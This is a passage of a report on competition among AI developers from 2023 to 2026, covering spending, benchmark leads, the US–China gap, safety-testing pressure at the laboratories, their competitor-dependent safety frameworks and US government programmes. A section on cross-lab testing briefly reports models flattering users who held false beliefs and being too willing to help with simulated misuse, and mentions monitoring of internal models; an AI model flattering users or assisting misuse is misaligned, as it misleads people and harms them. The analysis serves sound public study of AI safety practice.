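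Capital spending has begun to exceed the cash the companies' businesses bring in. In the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together had $36.4 billion left after capital spending. A year later they were $45.2 billion short, and Meta had its first such shortfall since it listed in 2012. Those three and Microsoft lost almost $900 billion of market value after reporting these results, but none of them cut its plans in response. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. The companies might have kept spending as their share prices fell because they feared being late more than wasting money, or because they expected enough customers to make the investment profitable.

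Chinese companies spend much less. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five American companies, the four above and Oracle, will spend about $764 billion in 2026, compared with $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance.

The largest operating AI data centre in September 2026 was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with about 946 megawatts of capacity, according to a ranking by the research organisation Epoch AI. That is close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. Very few organisations could build a site this size with their own money.

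### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead the index between then and June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

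The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says the lead changed hands 17 times and treats this as a sign of much fiercer competition. Companies kept their leads for longer than these numbers suggest, because the index counts each model separately and a company's new model often overtakes its own earlier one. The index shows four leaders between April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 took first place, and November, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro moved ahead, but all four were OpenAI models. The index also counts any higher score as a new lead, even if the difference is within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that counting only clear differences would make several of the leads moderately longer.

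The top companies were close in late 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in November. Zvi reported in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra was three points behind it on that index and level with it on Epoch AI's. Anthropic had predicted in a 2023 investor presentation, obtained by TechCrunch, that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch, but none of the top three companies has gained such a lead over the other two.

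Close scores do not prove that the laboratories' unreleased models are equally close. Companies keep their strongest models to themselves for months, and these indexes cover only what outsiders can test or developers choose to report.

### The gap to Chinese and open-weight models

Epoch AI also measures how many months Chinese models are behind American ones. For any given day, it takes the best Chinese score and finds the last day when the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.4 when it came out on 20 April 2026. The best American score was last at that level on 18 November 2025, just before Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.4, so by this method the gap was five months. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

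Most leading Chinese models have open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models from any country have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

The gap looked much smaller in July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The model beat the leading American models in tests of front-end coding, the part of programming concerned with what users see. Axios reported that K3 had reset the race overnight (*China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026). On Moonshot's own benchmarks, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 tests, but beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). A joint American and British government assessment also found it significantly weaker than the newest American models at hacking.

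By 27 November Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, 18 points below Fable 5.2. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that the gap between Chinese and American models may have grown to as much as nine months, partly because Zhipu and DeepSeek are short of chips. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also estimates about nine months. It starts from the usual estimate of seven and adds two, based on the writer's own judgement, because American companies tend to hold new models back for longer before release.

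Some reports give the gap between American and Chinese AI as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) relays a Bloomberg Intelligence figure for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. Such percentages depend heavily on the scale. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 on Arena, a site where people choose between two anonymous answers, and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. The difference is under 3%, but the zero on that scale is arbitrary. The scores predict that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. That is a small advantage in ordinary conversation, and it is little help in judging how the two would compare on a week-long research task.

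Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models months behind, while commentators have kept describing China as about to win. The gap in months is the better measure for studying a race because it estimates how long a rival would need to catch up. Current evaluations suggest that American developers lead Chinese developers as a group by roughly half a year, and that the gap between the three leading American companies is much smaller or nonexistent.

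### Staff who leave to start rivals

Former OpenAI employees started three of its competitors, Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, recruited xAI's first team from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and most of that team had left by early 2026. California, where many of these companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law still bars employees from taking documents and code, but they can take what they have learned about which approaches work.

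The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence all thought that existing laboratories could not be relied on to build the technology safely. By starting their own companies, they increased the number of competitors, which in the 2013 model makes the race more dangerous. Not everyone who leaves a laboratory starts another. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 because he did not want to contribute to what he saw as its race with OpenAI.

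Established companies have also paid very large sums to hire people. Altman claimed in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though a Meta executive said that very few people received such offers. Meta did hire Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT, as its chief scientist for superintelligence. It also hired Daniel Gross, who was running Safe Superintelligence. Companies sometimes hire a start-up's leaders and license its technology without buying the firm. Microsoft paid about $650 million for such a deal with Inflection, Suleyman's previous company, and Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer. These deals can remove a competitor, as when Inflection stopped trying to build frontier models. They can also give a late starter like Microsoft a team that has already built a frontier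 model.

### Published methods and copied outputs

Google published the transformer, the basic design that every later competitor used. Research papers still spread ideas quickly, although the Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some of its papers by six months to protect its position. Open weights save competitors even more work. For example, the American start-up Cognition made its coding model SWE-2.1 by further training a model that Moonshot had published, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*.

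A developer can also learn from a closed model through distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has estimated how much this helps Chinese developers. According to ChinaTalk's account of the calculation, the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. They are about six and a half months ahead, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation. The estimate is based on scarce evidence, and it overstates the effect of distillation if anything else helped Chinese developers catch up.

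ChinaTalk names several other possibilities. Followers can adopt efficiency gains that the leaders have already tested. Frontier laboratories pay a premium for specialised datasets and simulated tasks for training, which often sell for far less months later. Theft of secrets may also help followers. All of these make it cheaper to follow than to lead, so a laboratory that spends more to move ahead also makes it cheaper for others to catch up.

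Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of collecting its models' answers. It attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax in February 2026 and 151 million to Alibaba in September. China's embassy rejected similar accusations against Moonshot as unfounded. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic's early evidence suggests that this and other defences have cut the data available to copiers by 90% to 99%. The defences are weaker for coding, because a coding product is useful only if customers can see the changes the model makes to their files.

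### Chip suppliers and release dates

Chipmakers spread the race by selling to all sides. Nvidia supplies nearly every American programme and has invested in several of them, and it earns more if many companies compete than if one wins. A new company with enough money can rent computing power from a cloud provider and start training within months. But advanced chips are scarce, and companies reserve them years ahead, partly because they worry that rivals will take the supply. Each large order gives other companies a reason to place their own.

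In early 2026 Chinese developers expected DeepSeek to release its V4 model before the Lunar New Year holiday, which began on 17 February. Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* reports that nearly all the leading Chinese laboratories rushed out new models in the weeks before the holiday because none wanted to look out of date by the end of it. DeepSeek did not release V4 until 24 April.

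## What competition has done to safety practice inside the laboratories, 2023 to 2026

A developer that hurries a launch to keep up with a rival may also hurry its safety tests, such as those that check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into protected computers. Since 2023, journalists, former employees and outside researchers have described cases in which laboratories shortened tests, published safety reports late or weakened their promises. During the same years, most of these laboratories also adopted safety practices that no law yet required, so competition may have both weakened and strengthened their safety work.

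### Testing time at OpenAI

OpenAI promised the White House in the summer of 2023 that it would test new models rigorously. The following spring, as it prepared GPT-4o for ChatGPT, some members of its safety team felt pressure to rush new tests for catastrophic risks, three people familiar with the work told the Washington Post in a story the Sun Journal reprinted. OpenAI's leaders had already set a launch date in May and invited staff to a party to celebrate. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reports that the tests took one week and quotes one of the sources as saying, "We basically failed at the process."

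OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", though it admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff. A member of its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, said that there had been enough time to finish the tests, according to Futurism's *We basically failed at the process*. But Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* reports that the same person said OpenAI had squeezed the tests to meet the launch date and was "rethinking our whole way of doing it". In both OpenAI's account and the team member's, the launch date limited the testing, but they differ on whether the testing was good enough.

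It is harder to tell whether competition set the date. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, apparently to get ahead of Google's announcements. But a company can want to draw attention away from a rival without fearing that the rival will overtake it.

In April 2025 the Financial Times, which had spoken to eight people who knew about the tests, reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave safety testers. Testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023, but OpenAI was now giving some of them days, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One tester called this reckless, and some researchers said that OpenAI no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that OpenAI had also reduced the resources for testing. Both summaries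 link the change to pressure from competitors.

The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the decline. In 2022 and 2023, testers had to work out what to look for in a new kind of model, and later teams could reuse their methods. OpenAI had also automated much of the work, which can save months without making the tests any worse. Its *Preparedness Framework*, published a few days after the Financial Times story, relies on automated tests for every covered model and adds slower studies by human experts when a group of senior safety staff asks for them.

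Automation does not explain why the remaining testers thought they had too little time. The dates also fit the competitive explanation, because OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before ChatGPT led Google and others to compete over chatbots. A better comparison would count the hours experts spent working on each model and the problems they found, since calendar time is a poor measure of either.

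### Late safety reports and changed promises

Developers usually publish a report, called a system card or model card, on how they tested a new model and what they found. In 2025 several reports came late or not at all:

| Product | Release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 2 February | 25 February |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None |
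| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August |

OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and did not need its own report. Google called the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, although anyone with an account could soon use it. A late report does not prove a lapse in testing, because the companies may have finished their tests before release and needed a few more weeks to write them up. But outsiders could not check the tests while the first users were trying the model. Google gained about three weeks in the market, and xAI about six, by releasing their models before their reports.

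xAI also missed a deadline that it had set for itself. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months, but took six. The delay may say more about a young company with few safety staff than about the race, though a company that hires engineers much faster than safety staff has usually made a choice about what matters most.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, which was studying how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for compute. The promise covered four years, so OpenAI still had time to keep it, but the company had already dissolved the team. A company gives up more by assigning scarce chips to safety research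 when it has competitors, but a monopolist short of chips would also have to choose between safety research and other uses.

Anthropic (2026) lists shortfalls from its safety policy's first year, including a round of tests that finished three days late and some tests that left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. The company then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval had produced hurried tests. In May 2025 it also narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models, so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under that standard. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which does not depend on a few employees stealing one. That argument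 is reasonable, but adopting it a week before a launch invites the suspicion that the company changed the standard to suit the launch.

### Safety staff who left

Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get compute. Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) treats resignations like Leike's as evidence that laboratories were already giving up safety for speed, as its race model predicts.

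Leike knew what his team had requested and received, and his account of the compute agrees with Fortune's. His account is weaker evidence of why OpenAI made those decisions. Sutskever, who left the same week, had voted to dismiss Altman six months earlier, and the two sides had reasons to distrust each other that were unrelated to Google. Resignation letters are also a biased sample, because contented employees do not write them. Leike went on to do similar work at Anthropic, so his departure weakened safety research at OpenAI but strengthened it at a rival.

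### Safeguards that depend on rivals

The laboratories' safety frameworks, which are their published policies on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards, contain more direct evidence of how competition affects them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all written theirs so that a rival's actions can change what they require of themselves.

OpenAI's framework has two levels of danger. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with Critical capability needs them during development too. Under the heading "Marginal risk", the framework considers a rival that releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements for the same kind of danger, on three conditions:

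- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reports criticism of the clause by Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against risks from advanced AI. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the new framework clearly better than the old one, but too vague about how well safeguards had to work to be much of a commitment. The clause may not last, since OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after GPT-6 Astra came close to the Critical level in hacking (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

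Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally. Earlier versions committed the company to stop training or releasing models if it could not make them safe enough, whatever other developers did. In February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that pledge with commitments that depend partly on what competitors do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic gave up the pledge because it expected this situation, which the policy acknowledges "has not yet arisen".

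There is at least one other explanation. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that under the old policy, Anthropic faced very expensive safeguards or even a pause if it declared that a model had crossed a danger threshold. This gave it a reason not to say so, and the public might have been misled about the risk. A company with no competitors would have had a weaker form of the same incentive, since it would have lost less by pausing.

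People also disagree about how firm the old pledge had been. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that people could easily have read the policy as a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One reader on the forum LessWrong objected that an earlier essay had described such policies as promises to delay "if needed", and that it would be odd to read an unstated exception into those words. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was giving up on hard commitments, but that doing so openly was more honest than quietly breaking them later.

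Google DeepMind similarly says in its framework that its safety measures would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection" (quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). It adds that its own use of these measures may depend on whether others adopt them.

Under its framework of February 2025, Meta also judges a model's danger against what attackers could already do with other tools. Meta would stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" one of several catastrophic attacks if the company could not reduce the risk.

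### If a rival released a dangerous model

Suppose a rival publishes the weights of a model that has no safeguards and can help people with a basic scientific education make a known biological weapon. Nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

OpenAI would first have to confirm that the rival's model was really this capable. It could then consider how much its own model would add to the danger. For example, before the rival's release, an unguarded OpenAI model might have raised the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 3%. If the rival's model had already raised it to 3%, an unguarded OpenAI model might raise it only to 3.2%. OpenAI's contribution would have fallen from 2 percentage points to 0.2. The framework gives no figure for a meaningful increase, so OpenAI's leaders would have to decide whether 0.2 points was meaningful.

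Five developers could each make this calculation, each conclude that its own fifth of a percentage point was too small to matter, and together add a whole point. OpenAI's first condition could prevent this if OpenAI counted what the other four were likely to do, but the framework does not require that. The third condition, that OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival, would help little because the rival has no safeguards, so almost any safeguard would satisfy the condition.

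Anthropic's policy is stricter in this case. It plans to maintain its existing protections against biological weapons regardless of what other companies do. Its commitments about competitors mostly concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic promises to delay such models if it is clearly ahead, but only while it believes its lead is significant. It also promises to delay them if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that its model is safe. In that situation, Anthropic must also match those competitors' precautions.

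Neither of Anthropic's promises would apply if a rival released a highly capable model without safeguards, because Anthropic would no longer be clearly ahead and not all of its competitors would be careful. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing, but the policy would not require it to. The promise that depends on Anthropic being clearly ahead may seldom apply in any case, because the three leading American companies have been overtaking one another every few months.

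| Developer | What its framework would let it do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lower its safeguards against biological weapons, if it meets the three conditions |
| Anthropic | Keep its biological safeguards as planned; for highly capable models, carry on or pause as it sees fit |
| Google DeepMind | Reconsider its safeguards, on no stated conditions |
| Meta | Treat its own model as less dangerous, because it would no longer be the only one that made the attack possible |

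Meta's approach may be the easiest for outsiders to miss, because Meta could reach a different answer without changing its rule, whereas OpenAI has to announce that it is lowering a requirement.

These clauses have a sensible purpose, because a safeguard that no longer prevents much harm still makes a product slower and more annoying to use, and customers might leave for a careless rival. But in the 2013 race model, teams cut their precautions in response to each other, and announcing such a response in advance makes it easier for everyone to expect it. OpenAI's version reduces this danger by requiring a public admission. Anthropic's could also lead to stronger safeguards, because it requires the company to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that works much better than its own and costs no more.

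### Frameworks that spread, and rivals that tested each other

Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which acknowledges that other organisations had already published policies of this kind. Google DeepMind published its policy in May 2024. Anterola and colleagues cite a 2025 count by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, which covered 12 published policies. Nine of the 12 defined capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. All 12 included some way of holding the company to account.

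The spread of these policies is the best evidence of a race to the top, because it happened while competition was growing. But companies adopted them partly under government pressure. Sixteen companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that they would publish such policies, and California and the European Union have since made parts of them compulsory. Anthropic's example may have persuaded officials that the idea was workable, in which case it influenced other companies through governments as much as through the market.

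In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual protections switched off, and published the results on 27 August. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one set of factual tests because they were unsure of the answers, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse, and that nearly all the models, including its own, sometimes flattered users who held false beliefs.

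The two companies showed that competitors could expose weaknesses in each other's models without losing control of their secrets. But they tested only models already on sale, so a bad result could not have delayed a launch. That month Anthropic had cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, which shows how easily commercial suspicion could end such an arrangement.

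Some safety measures have been burdensome. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the break-in at Hugging Face adds about 20% to the compute it needs, according to Constantin. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes controls that begin long before release, with sealed-off environments for research and close monitoring of models that only employees can use. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI's leaders have said its September pause weakened its competitive position, and that they want common standards so that careful developers do not fall behind. A company in a simple race to the bottom would not have accepted these burdens, though OpenAI did so only after a serious accident.

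### Recruits, customers and the cost of leading

Dario Amodei has given the fullest account of how competition might improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes thousands of recruits, many of whom joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them. After a few do, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in it. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

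The mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete intensely for a small number of researchers, many of whom worry about safety. But Amodei gives no figures and does not name a practice that spread this way. He also runs Anthropic, the company that benefits most from this account. Records of job offers could test his claim. If he is right, a practice should spread first to the companies that lose the most candidates to Anthropic, and soon after those losses.

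Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but sees a flaw. A candidate who wants a job at Anthropic may praise its safety practices to fit in, and the company that loses the candidate may then overestimate how much those practices matter to recruits. Mowshowitz still thinks the effects are usually good.

Mowshowitz mainly objects that Anthropic influences others by building some of the most capable models, which gives its competitors a reason to build more capable models as well as safer ones. Amodei concedes much of this. He writes that leading gives Anthropic more influence but also accelerates the whole field, and that a company that is behind can still exert this influence, though less strongly. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic could run the race to the top from second place. He also considers Anthropic's standards far too low for superintelligence,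 so he sees little benefit in persuading others to match them.

The disagreement is partly about how much Anthropic's position at the front speeds up AI development, and how much its example makes other companies' models safer. Nobody has measured either. Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it does not. If Amodei is right, the sacrifices show that Anthropic is sincere, but its strategy could still make the race more dangerous overall.

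### How outsiders grade the laboratories

The Future of Life Institute has published an AI Safety Index since 2024. For the December 2025 edition, it used public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies to collect evidence on 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, planning for existential risk, governance and information sharing. Eight independent experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

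| Company | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | D | 1.17 |
| Zhipu | D | 1.12 |
| Meta | D | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | D | 1.02 |
| Alibaba | D− | 0.98 |

No company got more than a D for its plans to control AI that surpasses people. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI and chose the indicators, so a company could fairly complain that the scale is harsh. The ranking is harder to dispute, because the experts judged all eight companies against the same questions. Companies that publish little lose marks for it, whatever they do in private.

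The three companies with the best models also had the three best grades. This fits the finding, in one version of the 2013 model, that weaker teams take fewer precautions, and counts against the idea that the leaders must have taken the fewest. But the leaders are also richer and have larger safety teams, and most of the other companies are Chinese and face different laws and expectations about disclosure. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both scored slightly higher than in the July 2025 edition, but the institute had changed some of its indicators in between, so the rise is weak evidence that their practices improved.

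Grades of this kind cannot show whether a given level of danger triggers safeguards at every company. Anterola and colleagues compared the thresholds of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and had trouble matching them even for hacking, where the evidence was best. OpenAI's High threshold depends on what a model can do, such as attacking reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm would follow. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's Critical threshold had no counterpart at the other two companies. Anthropic had no hacking threshold, because it had put off deciding where to set one and then dropped the category in February 2026.

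Anterola and colleagues propose translating these thresholds into expected harm per year, which is the number of attacks times the chance that each succeeds times the damage from each success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attacks a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $1 million, for a total harm of $20 million. If AI raised the number of attacks to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the total would be $45 million, and AI would account for the extra $25 million. A company that let only vetted customers use the model would count only a fraction of that extra harm. Regulators could then set a single dollar limit for all companies.

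The method depends on uncertain inputs. Anterola and colleagues put the world's annual losses from cybercrime at about $500 billion, but the estimate they use ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they chose many of the other values themselves for illustration. They found too little evidence to set any limit for biological weapons. For AI that automates AI research, they suggest measuring whether progress has sped up, which all three companies' thresholds already imply in some form.

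Mismatched thresholds can also contribute to a race to the bottom. If outsiders cannot compare two companies' policies, one company can adopt a weaker policy and still claim to be as careful as its rival. The rival then bears the burden of a stricter policy without getting credit for it.

### How to tell whether competition caused a lapse

Organisations also skip precautions when no rival is close behind them. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 despite engineers' warnings about the cold, largely because it had already postponed the flight several times and had a schedule to keep. OpenAI's launch party for GPT-4o is evidence of the same kind of schedule pressure. To blame competition, one would have to show that the company dropped a test or safeguard it considered necessary, and would have kept it if its rivals had been further behind.

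Internal documents could show this for a single case. A message in which an executive cancelled a test because Google was about to launch would be much stronger evidence than an anonymous complaint about a deadline. Emails from Musk's lawsuit revealed that OpenAI's founders feared Google, but nothing comparable has come out about GPT-4o.

Across many launches, a researcher could compare how long a developer tested its models when it expected a rival's release within weeks and when it did not. The models would have to be about equally novel, because a small update needs less testing. Developers would also have to publish when they started and finished testing and how many hours experts spent on it. A safety practice that companies adopt just before a law requires it is weak evidence that competition is causing a race to the top.

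In early 2026, Chinese developers hurried to release models before an expected DeepSeek release that did not come. This may offer a useful test of how competition affects safety testing, because the pressure to release depended on when they expected DeepSeek to act, not on whether their own models were ready. If they tested those models for less time than similar ones they released later in the year, competition would be the most likely reason.

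## The United States government, 2024 to 2026

In November 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended that the United States pursue AGI as a national project. Congress has not created such a project, but the federal government has since helped private companies build advanced AI, bought their products and started a large programme to use AI in science. Some of these efforts have names that suggest a state AGI programme, but their funding and stated goals are a better guide to what they do.

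### The proposal for a Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) advises Congress on how economic ties with China affect national security. All 12 members approved its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which contains 32 recommendations. The first is for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

The USCC proposed that Congress give the executive branch money and authority to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also proposed that the secretary of defence give AI supplies a "DX rating", which moves government orders ahead of everyone else's. *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, an essay by the policy analyst Dean Ball, explains that this would put the government first in line for every Nvidia chip and for computing in existing data centres, but would not let it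 seize companies. Private companies would therefore do much of the work, while the government paid and set the priorities. The USCC did not propose a budget or say who would lead the project.

The USCC's report also gave almost no evidence that a race to AGI was under way. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, an article published on the same day, found only a handful of references to AGI in the report's 793 pages, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", but the article found nothing in the report to support him. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the USCC's statement that the two countries were "neck and neck", but that statement was about critical and emerging technologies in general. Epoch AI's later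 measurements put China months behind in AI models.

The USCC's definition of AGI was also unclear. It described systems "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains, which would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. An AI that matched people without surpassing the best of them would meet only the first part of the definition, so Congress could not have told when the project had succeeded.

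The article also lists technical mistakes, such as calling OpenAI a model and referring to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. These suggest that the drafters did not know the field well, but they have no bearing on what China was doing, so the lack of evidence is a more serious criticism. Ball thought the recommendation read as if it had been added late, perhaps to test the public's reaction.

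The article compares the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. New intelligence showed that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens. DARPA's use of Japan in 1983 is a closer parallel because it also concerned AI, though there is no evidence that the commissioners doubted their own claim, as DARPA's director did.

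### Stargate and the AI Action Plan

On 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, Trump announced Stargate at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Stargate was a new company that intended to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI. The initial investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, and the federal government put in no money. Trump offered to use emergency declarations to help the project get electricity.

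OpenAI said in its announcement that the partners looked forward to developing AGI. Stargate is therefore part of an AGI programme, but the programme is OpenAI's rather than the government's. The government contributed publicity and a promise of faster approvals. President Joe Biden had offered similar help a week earlier, when he ordered agencies to make federal land available for AI data centres that companies would pay for.

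The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan says the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI and lists more than 90 actions, including faster permits for data centres, fewer regulations and more exports of American AI. It also calls for testing frontier models for national security risks. Under one action, similar to the DX rating but on a smaller scale, the Pentagon would arrange in advance for priority access to commercial computing during a national emergency. The plan does not make AGI a national goal, and only Congress can fund its actions. Ball, who had criticised the USCC's proposal, helped draft the plan as a White House adviser.

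In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee some of the borrowing for AI infrastructure, then withdrew the suggestion. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, saying that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models and that others would take the place of any that failed.

### What Congress has paid for the Genesis Mission

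The Department of Energy and its national laboratories run the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025. The department grew partly out of the Manhattan Project, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Trump's order gave the mission no money of its own and made its work depend on what Congress provided.

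In the tax and spending law of July 2025, Congress had already given the department $150 million for AI models trained on scientific data. In December the department announced more than $320 million of investments for the mission, which may have included some of that money. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend $320 million on capital projects in less than four hours.

The department's budget for basic science is much larger, but it is a poor measure of Genesis. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Congress Cuts Dept of Energy Dollars Shifts IIJA Funding* puts science funding for the 2026 fiscal year at $8.4 billion, more than the administration had requested. For 2027, the Department of Energy's *Budget in Brief* requests $7.14 billion for the Office of Science, about 15% less. That office also pays for particle accelerators, fusion research and other work unrelated to AI, so its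 budget could fall while spending on Genesis rose.

AGU (2026), a society of earth and space scientists, reports that in June 2026 an appropriations committee supported the Genesis mission but requested more detail about its costs and the infrastructure it needed. The mission had launched more than six months earlier.

In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations to work on the mission, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. It had already announced Solstice, a computer with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on a similar number of processors, so a machine of this size could in principle train a frontier model, but the mission's stated goal is still faster scientific discovery, not AGI.

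### The Pentagon as a customer

The defence act that Trump signed in December 2025 mentions AGI by name. It required the Pentagon to form an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026 to study where advanced AI was heading, including systems that might reach AGI. The committee must also assess how far rivals such as China have got, and recommend how the armed forces should adopt and control advanced AI. Its report is due by 31 January 2027. The committee's task is to plan for AGI, whoever builds it, and the act gives it no money to build anything.

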